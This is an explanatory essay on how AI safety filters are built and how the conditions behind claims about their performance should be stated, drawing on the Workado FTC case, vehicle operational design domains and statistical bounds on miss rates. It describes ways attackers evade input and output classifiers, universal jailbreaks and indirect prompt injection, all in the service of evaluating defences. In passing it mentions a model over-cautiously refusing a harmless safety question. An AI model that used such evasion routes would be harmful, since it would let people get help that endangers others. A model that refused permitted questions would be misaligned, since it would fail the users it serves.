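# Stating the conditions under which an AI safety filter's claims hold

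## Safety filters and the figures quoted for them

A safety filter is any mechanism that stops an AI model from giving harmful help. The term covers both refusals that developers train into the model and separate programs that check its inputs and outputs. AI companies publish figures for how well their filters work, such as the share of harmful requests a filter blocked or the number of hours outside experts spent attacking it without success. Each figure comes from a test in which the testers chose the kinds of request, the languages, and how much time and skill the attackers had. Different choices can produce very different figures.

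### The Workado case

In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, brought a case involving this problem. It accused Workado, an Arizona company, of making unsupported claims for its AI Content Detector. The detector sorted text into human-written and AI-written but blocked nothing, so it was not a safety filter. Many safety filters also work by sorting text into two classes, though, and the figures for them can go wrong in the same way.

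Workado advertised 98.3 percent accuracy on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, the model behind Workado's detector came from students in Norway, who built it for an undergraduate thesis on machine-written academic text and then posted it online for anyone to use. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and the accuracy of about 98 percent came from tests on more academic text. On their project page, *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models*, Sivesind and Winje labelled such results "in-domain", meaning that the test texts were of the same kind as the training texts, but Workado's advertising omitted this label.

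The students had measured much lower figures on other kinds of writing. On a mix of human and AI text from outside academia, the model sorted at best 74.5 percent of all texts correctly, and it recognised 53.2 percent of the AI-written ones. The FTC's complaint distinguishes these two measures, but its press release rounded the second to 53 percent and called it the accuracy on general-purpose content. In the same release, the head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau compared the product to a coin toss.

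The 98 percent figure was about right for research abstracts. But Workado sold the detector mainly to people who wrote marketing copy and other plain prose, and the FTC alleged that the company never tested it for "these different conditions of use". Workado had also advertised that the detector was trained on blog posts and Wikipedia entries, so a customer who checked which kinds of text the figure applied to would have been misinformed.

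Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the FTC approved the final order by three votes to none. The *Decision and Order* of August 2025 requires the company to have competent evidence for any claim when it makes it, and to keep documents explaining why its test data suit "the expected use cases". The Center for AI and Digital Policy had asked the FTC to make Workado also publish its detectors' efficacy on its website. The FTC declined, so Workado does not have to publish its explanation of why the test data suit those uses.

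### How a filter is built

OpenAI protects GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, with several filters at once. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) lists trained refusals, classifiers that run around the model, and offline detection, which lets the company find and disrupt abuse after it happens.

Developers create trained refusals by teaching the model to decline certain requests itself, without an outside check. The requests it refuses can vary by user. Astra, for example, refuses a broader range of risky cybersecurity requests from accounts that OpenAI has assessed as higher risk.

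A classifier scores how likely a piece of text is to be harmful. A separate model that labels prompts, answers or actions as safe or unsafe is called a guard model. An input classifier scores the user's prompt before the model answers, and an output classifier scores the answer. Because each works with only half of the conversation, attackers can get past an input classifier by scattering a request across innocent-looking pieces, and past an output classifier that has no access to the prompt by getting the model to answer in code words.

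*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports both weaknesses in an earlier system at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The researchers replaced that system's two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the prompt. Attackers then succeeded about half as often per attempt, though this comparison rests on only 13 serious breaches of the old system and 2 of the new one. The new classifier cost about 50 percent more to run, so the researchers then put a cheaper classifier in front of it.

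Suppose a user asks a chatbot with such a two-stage system why mixing two household cleaners is dangerous. The prompt goes first to the small classifier, which screens all traffic and gives it a high score because the question concerns toxic gas. A high score at this stage only sends the exchange to the larger, more accurate classifier and does not trigger a refusal. This happened with about 10 percent of traffic in the version that Cunningham and colleagues tested. The larger classifier gives the question a low score, and the main model starts to answer. The model could still refuse because of its training, and an over-cautious one might. If it explains the danger instead, the classifier keeps scoring the answer every few words, taking the question into account. If the text moved from the danger of the fumes to a method for making them in quantity, the score would pass the limit and the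 system would cut the answer off. Here the score stays low, so the user receives the full answer without learning that a second classifier was involved.

### Policy, threshold and the two kinds of error

A safety filter needs a policy, a set of written rules that define what counts as harmful. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post introducing the company's first system of this kind, gives the simple example of a policy that allows recipes for mustard but forbids recipes for mustard gas. Working policies need much more detail. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes a method in which a model compares each conversation with a long written definition, including boundary notes and examples, and marks intent and content separately. The conversation counts as harmful if either mark is positive, so a user's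 request for abusive messages can count even if the assistant refused it. If the rule considered only content, that conversation would not count, and the same filter would have different error rates.

A classifier's score is a number, so the developer also has to choose a threshold, the score above which the filter blocks. Kuamr, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, write the rule in symbols: a text y passes if S(y) ≤ τ, where S(y) is its risk score and τ is the threshold. The filter can then err in two ways, and each has its own rate:

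- Miss rate = P(filter passes y | y is harmful), the share of harmful cases that the filter lets through.
- False-block rate = P(filter blocks y | y is harmless), the share of harmless cases that the filter blocks.

The error rates in the table below are invented, but the harassment rate is real. *Improving Labeling Consistency* reports that harassment makes up 0.88 percent of production traffic, so 100,000 conversations would contain 880 harmful ones and 99,120 harmless ones.

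| Threshold | Harmful cases let through | Miss rate | Harmless cases blocked | False-block rate | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (strict) | 44 | 5% | 1,982 | 2.0% | 98.0% |
| Middle | 132 | 15% | 496 | 0.5% | 99.4% |
| High (lenient) | 308 | 35% | 99 | 0.1% | 99.6% |
| No filter | 880 | 100% | 0 | 0% | 99.1% |

Switching from the lenient setting to the strict one prevents 264 misses but adds 1,883 false blocks. Whether the switch is worthwhile depends on the harm. It may well be worthwhile for help with a weapon, but probably isn't for rude messages.

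The accuracy column shows why a filter's accuracy figure can mislead. Harm is so rare in this traffic that a system with no filter is right 99.1 percent of the time, while the strict filter, which stops 95 percent of the harm, has the lowest accuracy, at 98.0 percent. Accuracy also changes with the mix of cases in the test. The labelling study deliberately oversampled harmful conversations, taking 200 flagged and 1,000 unflagged ones per category, so it had to reweight its results to match real traffic.

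Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic limited refusals of harmless conversations first. They set the exchange classifier's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1 percent of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and then measured how the system held up under attack. OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, are an example of a move towards strictness. OpenAI reported that the model's cybersecurity safeguards block "roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity" than those of earlier models, and acknowledged friction for benign users, who can retry their prompts on a less capable model. This figure is neither a miss rate nor a false-block rate. In the table, the strict filter blocks about four times as many conversations as the lenient one, and nearly nine in ten of the additional conversations it blocks are harmless.

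Kuamr and colleagues, whose employer Enkrypt AI sells filters, go further and propose that any attempt to reduce misses must cost users something in usefulness or convenience. With one classifier and a moving threshold, that is close to arithmetic. A better classifier can improve both rates at once, though. Anthropic's first production-ready version raised refusals by 0.38 percent in a sample of 5,000 conversations, as the paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported. The 2026 system flagged 0.05 percent of production traffic and resisted attack better. (A flag rate includes the harmful exchanges, so it only approximates the false-block rate.)

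### Red-teaming and jailbreaks

Error rates on ordinary traffic don't account for deliberate attempts to beat the filter. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to give help its filter should have blocked. Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose, with human or automated testers, so that the developer learns of its weaknesses before anyone else exploits them.

Most jailbreaks are narrow. A universal jailbreak is one method that works across most requests in a harmful category, so it is far more useful to an attacker, who doesn't have to start again with each question. The conditions for calling a jailbreak universal still need to be stated. Cunningham and colleagues define it as one that consistently gets past the safeguards on a majority of the test questions in a domain. They report as their headline result that, after more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming,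 no attack drew answers to all eight of their questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in as much detail as an unprotected model gives. An attack that consistently worked on only five of the eight would be universal under their definition without contradicting that result.

### A claim and its operating envelope

In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI reported that Astra refuses 91.5 percent of requests in the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, against 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The operating envelope of a claim like this about a filter is the stated set of conditions under which the developer means the claim to hold. Engineers of automated vehicles use a related term, operational design domain, for the conditions in which they design a vehicle to function. When a percentage is given without an operating envelope, readers tend to assume that it holds under a broad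 range of conditions.

Two days later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, gave the conditions for a set of jailbreak tests that includes cybersecurity. Other AI models had written the prompts after being instructed to jailbreak earlier GPT models. OpenAI tested the model alone, without the classifiers that surround it in production, and warned that the older models' scores on these prompts do not represent real traffic. If the 91.5 percent comes from tests like these, it probably understates how often the whole system would stop the same requests. Part of the lead over GPT-5.6 Sol would also come from the choice of prompts, because they were written to jailbreak older models.

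Five conditions matter for nearly every claim about a safety filter's performance, including input distribution, language and medium. Input distribution is the mix of cases in the test, from everyday questions to hand-picked hard ones. OpenAI built its main safety benchmark around conversations that its existing models were not yet handling well, so the benchmark's error rates do not carry over to average use. Language matters because a filter that works in English may work less well in Swahili. Anthropic translated some of its classifiers' training examples into other languages, which is a sensible precaution but does not measure how well the classifiers work in those languages. The medium may be text, images or audio, and OpenAI has a separate set of tests for requests that combine text with images.

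Attacker budget means the time, attempts, money, skill, knowledge and access that the tester assumes an attacker has. OpenAI specifies the number of attempts in its tests with multi-turn attackers, and the model succeeds only if it avoids unsafe help in every attempt. The remaining condition is agentic context, in which the model calls tools and acts over many steps. The model can take a harmful action and still end with a harmless message, so OpenAI's agentic tests cover its actions as well as its reply.

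The Astra system card reports two figures for indirect prompt injection that differ in several of these respects. In this type of attack, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will handle, such as a web page. In OpenAI's own automated tests, Astra withstood 99.79 percent of the attacks on average. Gray Swan, an outside testing company, drew on 1,810 curated attacks in coding, computer-use and tool-use tasks, and estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario would succeed 8.5 percent of the time. Both the attacks and the number of attempts differed, so the gap cannot be attributed to either alone.

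## The operational design domain, from vehicles to language models

Makers of automated vehicles already state the operating conditions for their systems in a form that regulators can check. This form is based on SAE J3016, a standard from the engineering body SAE International. The standard defines an operational design domain (ODD) as the operating conditions under which a driving system, or one of its features, "is specifically designed to function". BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, repeats the definition and notes that the conditions can include the environment, geography, time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features.

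Mercedes-Benz had a narrow ODD in California. According to *autonomous vehicle testing permit holders* (2025), a list from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, the company could deploy its system on freeways and highways in four metropolitan areas and on two interstates, only in daytime and at up to 40 miles per hour. It could not deploy the system on flooded highways or in snowstorms, heavy fog, smoke or dust. Anyone can check these conditions with a map, a clock and a speedometer, except for deciding what counts as heavy fog.

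Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has a much broader ODD. Its *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) covers freeways, city streets and rural roads, all speed limits, all hours, and all rain and fog. The only weather exclusion is for driverless operation when snow or ice is widespread on the road. Waymo can restrict its cars further at any time, for example around certain road features, without changing the ODD. If a car meets conditions outside its current limits, its software should be able to bring it to a "minimal risk condition", such as a safe stop.

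### Designed for, deployed in, works in

An ODD describes the conditions that designers intended a system to handle. The conditions it meets in service can be different, and the international standard ISO 34503 calls these the target operational domain. FAME's *Target operational domain (TOD)* (2024), an entry in a European vocabulary for automated driving, defines this as where people will deploy the system and notes that it may include conditions outside the ODD. For example, a town with snowy winters might buy a shuttle designed for dry roads.

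Neither term covers the conditions in which the system actually works. Waymo's problems on freeways in 2026 show how much narrower these conditions can be than the stated domain. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to the US road safety regulator, describes six events in April in which its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. After similar incidents in May, Waymo halted freeway rides in four cities, then resumed them in late July with updated software. In November, three of its cars entered an active construction closure near Burlingame, California. Another, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), appeared to try to pass a highway patrol traffic break. The California DMV then barred Waymo from the state's freeways.

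The ODD statement Waymo filed in August included freeways and made no exception for construction zones, so the failures happened inside the stated domain. The DMV's terms for lifting the ban fit this reading. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles "within their operational design domain".

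A narrower ODD might not have prevented the incidents. An ISO vocabulary entry, *operational design domain*, gives the example of a system for slow traffic on access-controlled freeways, in fair weather, where the road is not under construction. A car can avoid construction zones only if it detects them ahead or its operator knows about them, and the cars in Phoenix did not recognise the closure signs. Operators could route cars around closures only when road agencies announce them.

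Text classifiers can have the same kinds of mismatch. The detector that Workado sold worked in the domain its student designers intended, but had trouble when it was used outside that domain. Waymo's cars drove on freeways, as their designers intended, but did not work reliably there. A customer could have discovered Workado's problem by reading an honest statement of the intended conditions, whereas Waymo's problem came to light only through performance on the road.

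### Khlaaf's proposal for general AI models

Heidy Khlaaf's *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), a position paper written for the security firm Trail of Bits, proposed extending ODDs from vehicles to AI models in general. Khlaaf objects that most audits examine general properties of an algorithm without specifying where people will use it. A general-purpose model has so many possible uses, each with its own risks, that she considers evaluating its safety "intractable" without defined operating conditions.

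She compares this with aviation, where authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no standard assessment for "generic" vehicles. In her view, nobody should have to evaluate a model for every conceivable task before assessing it for one. She asks instead for a separate risk assessment for each intended use, with an ODD described under five headings:

| Category | What the assessor records | Examples from Khlaaf's lists |
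|---|---|---|
| Application or domain | The field in which people use the system | Health, law, finance, journalism |
| Users and agents | Everyone with a part in the system, including people whose data it uses | End users, data labellers, human reviewers |
| Vector | The part of the system through which a hazard or attack can arise | Training data, model, interface, sensors |
| Protected characteristics | Groups that the system may harm disproportionately | Age, race, disability, language |
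| Assets | What the organisation needs to protect | Data, computing power, money, staff |

An assessor chooses an application and a level of the system to study, then checks every category for hazards that could arise from the combination. One of Khlaaf's entries concerns a skin-cancer classifier whose training data represent some groups poorly. The application is human health, the vector is training data, the protected characteristic is race, and the potential effect is a missed cancer on non-white skin. She rates this risk 2B, meaning "critical" in severity and "probable" in frequency. Determining such frequencies for AI systems is an open problem, which she leaves outside the paper's scope.

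The argument from intractability is strong for a whole model. Khlaaf's 17 application areas and 19 protected characteristics alone give 323 combinations, before counting users, vectors and assets. The argument is weaker for a safety filter, because the filter's policy already specifies the harm. A filter against help with chemical weapons must block the same help whether it is used in medicine, law or journalism. Its false-block rate probably depends on the field, though, since chemistry teachers ask more borderline questions than lawyers do.

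Khlaaf designed her categories for finding hazards, so they are also an imperfect fit for stating where a filter's measured rate holds. Language appears only among the protected characteristics, although for a filter it is also a technical condition. No category covers modality, such as text, images or audio. The vector category records where an attack enters, but not how much time or skill the attacker has. Khlaaf invites users of the scheme to add categories, so they could fill these gaps.

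### What the transfer assumes

Khlaaf does not lay out her case as a list of premises, but carrying the ODD over from cars to text filters seems to need four:

1. A safety claim means something only relative to conditions.
2. People can describe those conditions in terms that tests can apply.
3. Someone, or some part of the system, can notice when the conditions no longer hold.
4. Nobody chooses the inputs in order to defeat the system.

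Filters need stated conditions at least as much as cars do. A miss rate is a probability over some set of harmful cases, so it is undefined until somebody chooses the set. The ISO (2023) standard for specifying ODDs allows an unlimited domain only at level 5, the highest level of automation, at which a car can drive everywhere. Reporting a block rate without an operating envelope amounts to a similar claim that the filter works everywhere, usually based on a few test sets.

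Limiting the circumstances in which a system must work also leaves developers with less to prove about its safety, as Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) note in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. Much as Khlaaf does, they point out that a language model's hazards span every function and setting in which someone might use it. A company that builds a specific product on such a model can narrow that range. In their example, a medical-advice service has no need to ask its model for instructions on making chemical weapons, so its designers should make it unable to ask.

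### Describing the conditions

Some conditions on a filter's input are nearly as easy to check as a car's speed. A program can measure a prompt's length, detect an attached image and usually identify the language. Other conditions need judgement. If a developer limits a claim to "medical questions from ordinary users", someone has to decide which questions are medical and which users are ordinary, and careful people may disagree.

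Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, raise an objection that agreeing on terminology would not resolve. People define an ODD using human concepts, such as road layouts and rain, but a learned model processes arrays of numbers, and the limits of its competence may not match those concepts. Conditions that are hard for people, such as fog and rain, may not be the ones that are hard for the model. The paper shows a picture of street art on a building that an image model labelled as a bus, and few engineers would have thought to list murals among the driving conditions.

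They also cite the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an automated car repeatedly reclassified a pedestrian pushing a bicycle and lost information about the pedestrian's path each time. They think tightening the written ODD or testing more unusual cases will "at best" close a few more gaps, and may give engineers false confidence.

This objection seems to apply equally to text filters. A classifier processes tokens, which are numbered fragments of text, while "English chat messages" is a category natural to people. Suppose a filter misses 5 percent of harmful English messages overall, but half of the ones with some unusual formatting. If those make up 2 percent of the harmful test cases, they add only one percentage point to the overall miss rate. Testers who divide their results by language would not find this weakness.

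Ryan and McDermid propose that engineers still use a human-written domain to design and train the model. The engineers would then query the trained model to find out where it performs well, and compare the result with the written domain. For each gap, they would look for a safeguard elsewhere in the system, and retrain only if the gap was serious and they had no better way to deal with it. In service, they would monitor for departures from the model's real domain instead of the written one. Retraining can shift the model's real domain, so they would have to check it again after each update.

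The two researchers report no experiment and say they are unsure how feasible the approach is. Much of the difficulty is in translating the model's internal representation into terms a safety analyst can use. Some of the work is easier for a text filter than for a car, because developers can run the filter on millions of texts without endangering anyone. Red-teaming is already a partial interrogation, but successful jailbreaks show only scattered points where the filter fails, and the boundary between those points remains unknown.

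### Deriving the domain from data

In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (2026) try to replace the human-written description with one calculated from data. They point out that experts often leave an ODD incomplete because conditions interact in ways that are hard to foresee. For example, the right landing speed for an aircraft depends on the weather.

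Their method starts from records of operating conditions. Each record xᵢ is a list of numbers, such as speed and altitude, and gets a bell-shaped function around it:

αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ (x − xᵢ)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ (x − xᵢ))

The function equals 1 at the record itself and falls towards 0 as a new condition x moves away from it. The matrix Σᵢ controls how fast it falls in each direction. The method then combines the functions for all the records into one score:

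α(x) = 1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − αᵢ(x))

A new condition lies inside the domain if its score reaches a threshold ζ. Suppose two records give a new condition values of 0.6 and 0.5, and all others are too far away to affect the score. The combined score is 1 − (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.8. If ζ is 0.7, the condition is inside the domain, although neither record would be enough alone.

The researchers set the threshold using held-out records and a stated limit on how often the method may wrongly exclude a good condition. They can also supply examples known to be outside the domain. If one of these scores too high, the method shrinks the function that contributes most to its score, and repeats this until every such example falls below the threshold. They tested the method on synthetic data and a real aviation case.

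This does not by itself answer Ryan and McDermid, because the records show which conditions engineers counted as part of the domain, and a model could still perform badly in some of them. If engineers sorted the records by whether the model succeeded, they could bring the calculated domain closer to the real one.

Text poses a further problem because the method needs continuous numerical parameters. Developers can convert texts into numbers with an embedding, a learned representation that places similar texts close together. But embeddings can have hundreds of dimensions, and no customer could read a boundary drawn through them. The filter may also handle one text well and a nearby one badly. Christensen and colleagues excluded neural detectors from their method, reasoning that a learned detector would need its own assurance and, in a safety-critical design, its own ODD. An embedding is also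 learned, so it would raise the same problem.

### Leaving the domain, and inputs that attackers choose

For vehicles, University of York guidance requires the system to detect when its operating conditions no longer hold and then reach a safe state. Bloomfield and Rushby add that developers must assure this detection. Chatbots do poorly on a related task. *OffTopicEval* (2025) tested 20 models with downloadable weights in 21 narrow roles each and found that they frequently failed to refuse requests outside their role. Some may have recognised that a request was off topic and answered it anyway, so the result does not show that detection is impossible.

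The assumption that nobody chooses inputs to defeat the system is false for filters. Rain falls regardless of a car's weaknesses, but a jailbreaker looks for inputs that a filter handles badly, however rare they are in ordinary use. Khlaaf distinguishes safety, which protects the surroundings from a system, from security, which protects a system from hostile surroundings. She treats threats as one kind of hazard within a wider safety assessment. A filter for harmful requests needs both kinds of protection because an attacker defeats it to get help that could hurt other people.

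One way to deal with attackers is to make a guarantee that holds for any input. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025) calls a model domain-certified when the probability of output outside its target domain has an upper bound, even under attack. This makes a text domain mathematically testable, but the guarantee covers the topic of the output, not whether it is harmful. A certified chemistry tutor could stay on topic and still explain how to make something dangerous.

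### The domain as an assumption in a contract

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a position paper on agents, gives the ODD a more formal role. It builds on assume-guarantee contracts from systems engineering, which pair an assumption A with a guarantee Γ. If A holds, then Γ holds with at least a stated probability.

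The proposal has three layers of checks, each with its own contract. The first layer checks the agent's plan against the user's intent and the applicable rules. The second checks that the world is in a state covered by the operational design domain (ODD), and the third controls the action while it happens. Each layer relies on the guarantee of the layer before it. In the proposal's example, a caregiver sends a robot to visit three rooms, one of which is closed for a clinical procedure. The plan passes the first layer, but the second blocks the visit to the closed room. If the robot went outside its ODD, every later guarantee would no longer hold, even if its motors worked well.

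The probabilities can be multiplied if each is measured on cases where the earlier layers held. Three layers at 99 percent then give about 97 percent for the whole system. If engineers know only each layer's overall rate, they can subtract the failure rates from one to get a lower bound. Layers at 99, 97 and 95 percent give at least 91 percent. For three layers at 60 percent, the bound is below zero and therefore useless.

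A filter claim fits into a single contract. Let the assumption be that a harmful request arrives as English text from a user who makes no special effort to evade the filter, and let the guarantee be a miss rate of at most 5 percent. Outside the assumption the filter may still work, but the contract gives no figure, so a cautious customer has to count those cases as misses. If 90 percent of the harmful requests that a customer receives meet the assumption, the customer can rely on an overall miss rate of no more than

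(0.9 × 5%) + (0.1 × 100%) = 14.5%.

If only half of the requests meet the assumption, the bound rises to 52.5 percent. The developer's 5 percent figure remains true in both cases. An attacker can also send only requests that fall outside the assumption, and then the contract offers no protection.

Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to estimate such probabilities well from an agent's records, in which one step depends on another, or how to keep contracts valid as conditions drift. They also focus on safety and say little about security. The contract therefore lets developers write down an assumption about attackers but gives them no method for choosing it.

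### Which parts carry over

The contract form of a vehicle's operational design domain also works for filters, as does asking separately what a system was built for, what it will encounter and where it works. The vehicle engineers' list of conditions does not carry over, nor does the expectation that a system will stop safely at the edge of its domain. The largest difference is that filters face attackers, so a filter's performance figures can be badly misleading if they exclude hostile inputs, while a car's operational design domain can exclude them and still be useful.

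Filter developers also need to attach conditions to each claim, not just to the product. NIST, the US standards institute, makes a similar distinction for vehicles. It describes the ODD as a way for manufacturers to express design intent, and proposes a separate "operating envelope specification", a structured description of the driving environment that engineers can use to calculate performance. A filter may have one miss rate for ordinary users writing in English and another for experts who spend a week attacking it. Each rate needs its own operating envelope specification, even though the filter and its intended purpose are the same.

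Bloomfield and Rushby suggest dividing a domain that is too varied for one claim into micro-ODDs. These are small sets of driving conditions that each have a specialised backup system, and a detector selects the right backup. Filter developers could similarly divide their tests into cells, each covering one combination of conditions, such as Swahili text from an ordinary user in a chat. A customer would learn much more from separate figures for each cell than from a single average, but Ryan and McDermid's objection applies within every cell too. People choose the cells' boundaries, and a filter can do well on average in a cell while failing on a kind of input that nobody thought to separate.

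## Three kinds of claim: average, worst case and cost to the attacker

Even for a single cell, a claim such as "the filter works on Swahili text" could mean that the filter seldom misses a harmful Swahili request, that it never misses one from a specified set, or that an attacker needs a lot of effort to get past it. Let P be a distribution of harmful requests, S a set of them, and B an attacker budget.

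| Claim | Statement | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Average | A request drawn at random from P gets through with probability at most r | A random sample from P, correctly labelled |
| Worst case | No request in S gets through | A proof, or a check of every request in S |
| Cost | An attacker with budget B succeeds with probability at most q | Serious attempts by attackers with at least that budget |

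### Why one claim does not establish another

A filter with a low average miss rate can still fail in the worst case and take very little effort to attack. Suppose it misses 0.1 percent of harmful requests drawn from P. An attacker who sends 1,000 of them, each with an independent chance of getting through, succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. An attacker who knows a phrasing that always works needs only one attempt. That phrasing might account for one in 100,000 requests in P, so most tests would not include it.

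A worst-case claim implies a low average only if S contains everything that P can produce. A filter could block every small variation on 500 known prompts and still miss half of all other harmful requests. Attackers could then use requests outside S.

A cost claim does not rule out jailbreaks that take more than the budget to find. It may also reveal little about the average miss rate, because testers often count only large successes. Anthropic's eight-question result, for example, would still have held if the filter had occasionally let through an answer to one question. But if any single miss counts as a success, and an attacker making 100 independent draws from P succeeds at most 10 percent of the time, the miss rate on P can be no more than about 0.1 percent.

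### Exact bounds on a miss rate

Suppose a tester draws 3,000 harmful requests independently from P and the filter blocks them all. The observed miss rate is zero, but the true rate p could be higher. The probability of a clean run is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which shrinks as p grows. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.00100

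The tester can therefore state with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate on P is at most about 0.1 percent. A filter with a higher miss rate would pass such a test less than 5 percent of the time. When a test finds no misses, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of samples, so a bound of 0.01 percent needs about 30,000 samples.

This is a special case of a method that the statisticians Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. If the filter misses x of n requests, the upper bound is the p that solves

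Σₖ₌₀ˣ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.05

The left side is the probability of seeing x or fewer misses. Statisticians call the bound exact because it uses the binomial distribution itself. The usual textbook approximation, a bell curve around the observed rate, would give an upper bound of zero after a clean run. For 3,000 samples the exact bounds are:

| Misses | Observed miss rate | 95% upper bound |
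|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.16% |
| 3 | 0.10% | 0.26% |
| 10 | 0.33% | 0.56% |

These bounds are one-sided. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the two-sided version, which splits the 5 percent between an upper and a lower limit. For a clean run of 3,000, it gives an upper limit of 0.12 percent, so a developer should state which version produced a figure.

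Finding no harmful answers in a sample doesn't prove that the rate is zero. Nazeri and colleagues put one harmful prompt to a small open model, Llama 3.2 3B, and counted an answer as harmful if it contained any of three listed terms. With a budget of 1,000 generated tokens, they found no harmful answers by ordinary sampling and could say only that the probability was between 0 and 5.2 percent. Using the same budget for a search that favoured harmful continuations, they proved that the probability was at least 4 in 10 million, which is tiny for one user asking once but not zero.

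### The sampling assumption

The calculation requires each request to be an independent draw from P, but test sets often violate this requirement. If a tester writes 100 requests and makes 30 paraphrases of each, the test set has 3,000 prompts. But if the filter always treats paraphrases of the same request alike, the set provides only 100 independent trials, and a run with no failures gives an upper bound of 3 percent.

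Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) state the assumption formally in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*. They build a guard model by giving a general-purpose language model written instructions to block or allow each input. They look for instructions that keep the miss rate below a target while blocking few harmless inputs. Their guarantee assumes that the attacks in the certification set are independent draws from the same distribution as future attacks, and it makes the same assumption about the harmless examples.

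When developers try many sets of instructions, one may do well by luck. In the simpler of their two methods, the researchers generate 20 candidates in advance and divide the permitted 10 percent chance of a false certificate equally among them, so each must pass at the 0.5 percent level. To certify a miss rate below 10 percent, each candidate then needs to block 51 attacks out of 51, whereas a single candidate tested alone would need to block 22 out of 22. A developer who tunes a filter on a test set and then reports a bound from the same set without such a correction has a weaker guarantee than the formula suggests.

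In the prompt-injection tests, every certified set of instructions stayed within its target miss rate on fresh test data. The simpler method failed to certify any instructions in 4 of 12 settings, while a second method, which used the certification results to guide its search, succeeded in all 12. The targets were loose, at 10, 20 or 30 percent, and stricter targets meant blocking more harmless inputs. With one judge model and dataset, instructions certified at 10 percent let through 58 percent of harmless inputs, compared with 86 percent for those certified at 30 percent.

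The fresh test data came from a random split of the same datasets, so the results support the guarantee for those datasets only. Jawad and colleagues say that a change in the mix of attacks, the users or the judge model can invalidate it. The guarantee also doesn't cover repeated attempts. When they let an attacker try up to 100 times per example, instructions from one ordinary optimiser missed 80 percent of attacks. The strictest certified instructions missed at most 7 percent, which is encouraging, but the certificate doesn't guarantee that result.

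### Writing the distribution as a program

Other people can check an average claim only if they know the distribution P. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduced a small programming language for specifying such distributions. One Lumos program starts from a graph that links harmful questions with similar meanings. Each run chooses a question at random, then one of its neighbours, then an unused neighbour of that one. The program puts the three questions to a model in a single conversation, and a judge program labels each answer. The run counts as safe only if all three answers are safe. After the chosen number of runs, Lumos applies the Clopper–Pearson method to the number of safe runs.

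The three turns depend on each other, but the whole conversation is one sample, so only the runs have to be independent. Each run starts from the same state with new random numbers. The judge must not change during the test or remember earlier runs, so a language model acting as judge needs a new session for each run.

Writing P as a program also makes it easy to change. In another version, the next question moves closer to the harmful target if the model complied and further from it if the model refused. Chaudhary and colleagues also wrote tests for driving advice. They found with high confidence that the image-and-text model Qwen-VL gave safe answers at most 10 percent of the time in scenes with right turns in the rain.

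The bound applies only to what the judge labels unsafe, and Chaudhary and colleagues treat improving judges as a separate problem. If a judge labelled only half of the unsafe conversations as unsafe, a certified rate of 0.1 percent would allow a true rate of 0.2 percent. If a judge always missed one kind of harm, the certified rate would not include that harm at all.

### BEAVER's certificates

A model can answer the same prompt in many ways, and a sampled answer shows only one of them. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) calculates bounds on the probability that a model's answer to a given prompt will be acceptable. It builds a tree of possible answers. At each step it takes the most probable unfinished answer and runs the model once to get the probability of every possible next token. When an answer is complete, an automatic checker labels it acceptable or not.

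Suppose the program has found acceptable answers with a total probability of 70 percent and unacceptable ones with a total of 12 percent. The other 18 percent is unresolved, so the chance of an acceptable answer lies between 70 and 88 percent. These limits involve no sampling error. Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt risky if the chance of an acceptable answer is below 90 percent, so this prompt is risky whatever the unresolved answers turn out to be.

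The BEAVER experiments covered five open-weight models, with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters, on three tasks: leaking email addresses, completing code insecurely and continuing toxic text. Each task used 300 randomly drawn combinations of a basic request, from a set of 32 or 50, and an adversarial system prompt. Verifying a prompt in the code and toxicity tasks took about two minutes. On toxicity, BEAVER identified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling-based verifier, with fewer runs of the model.

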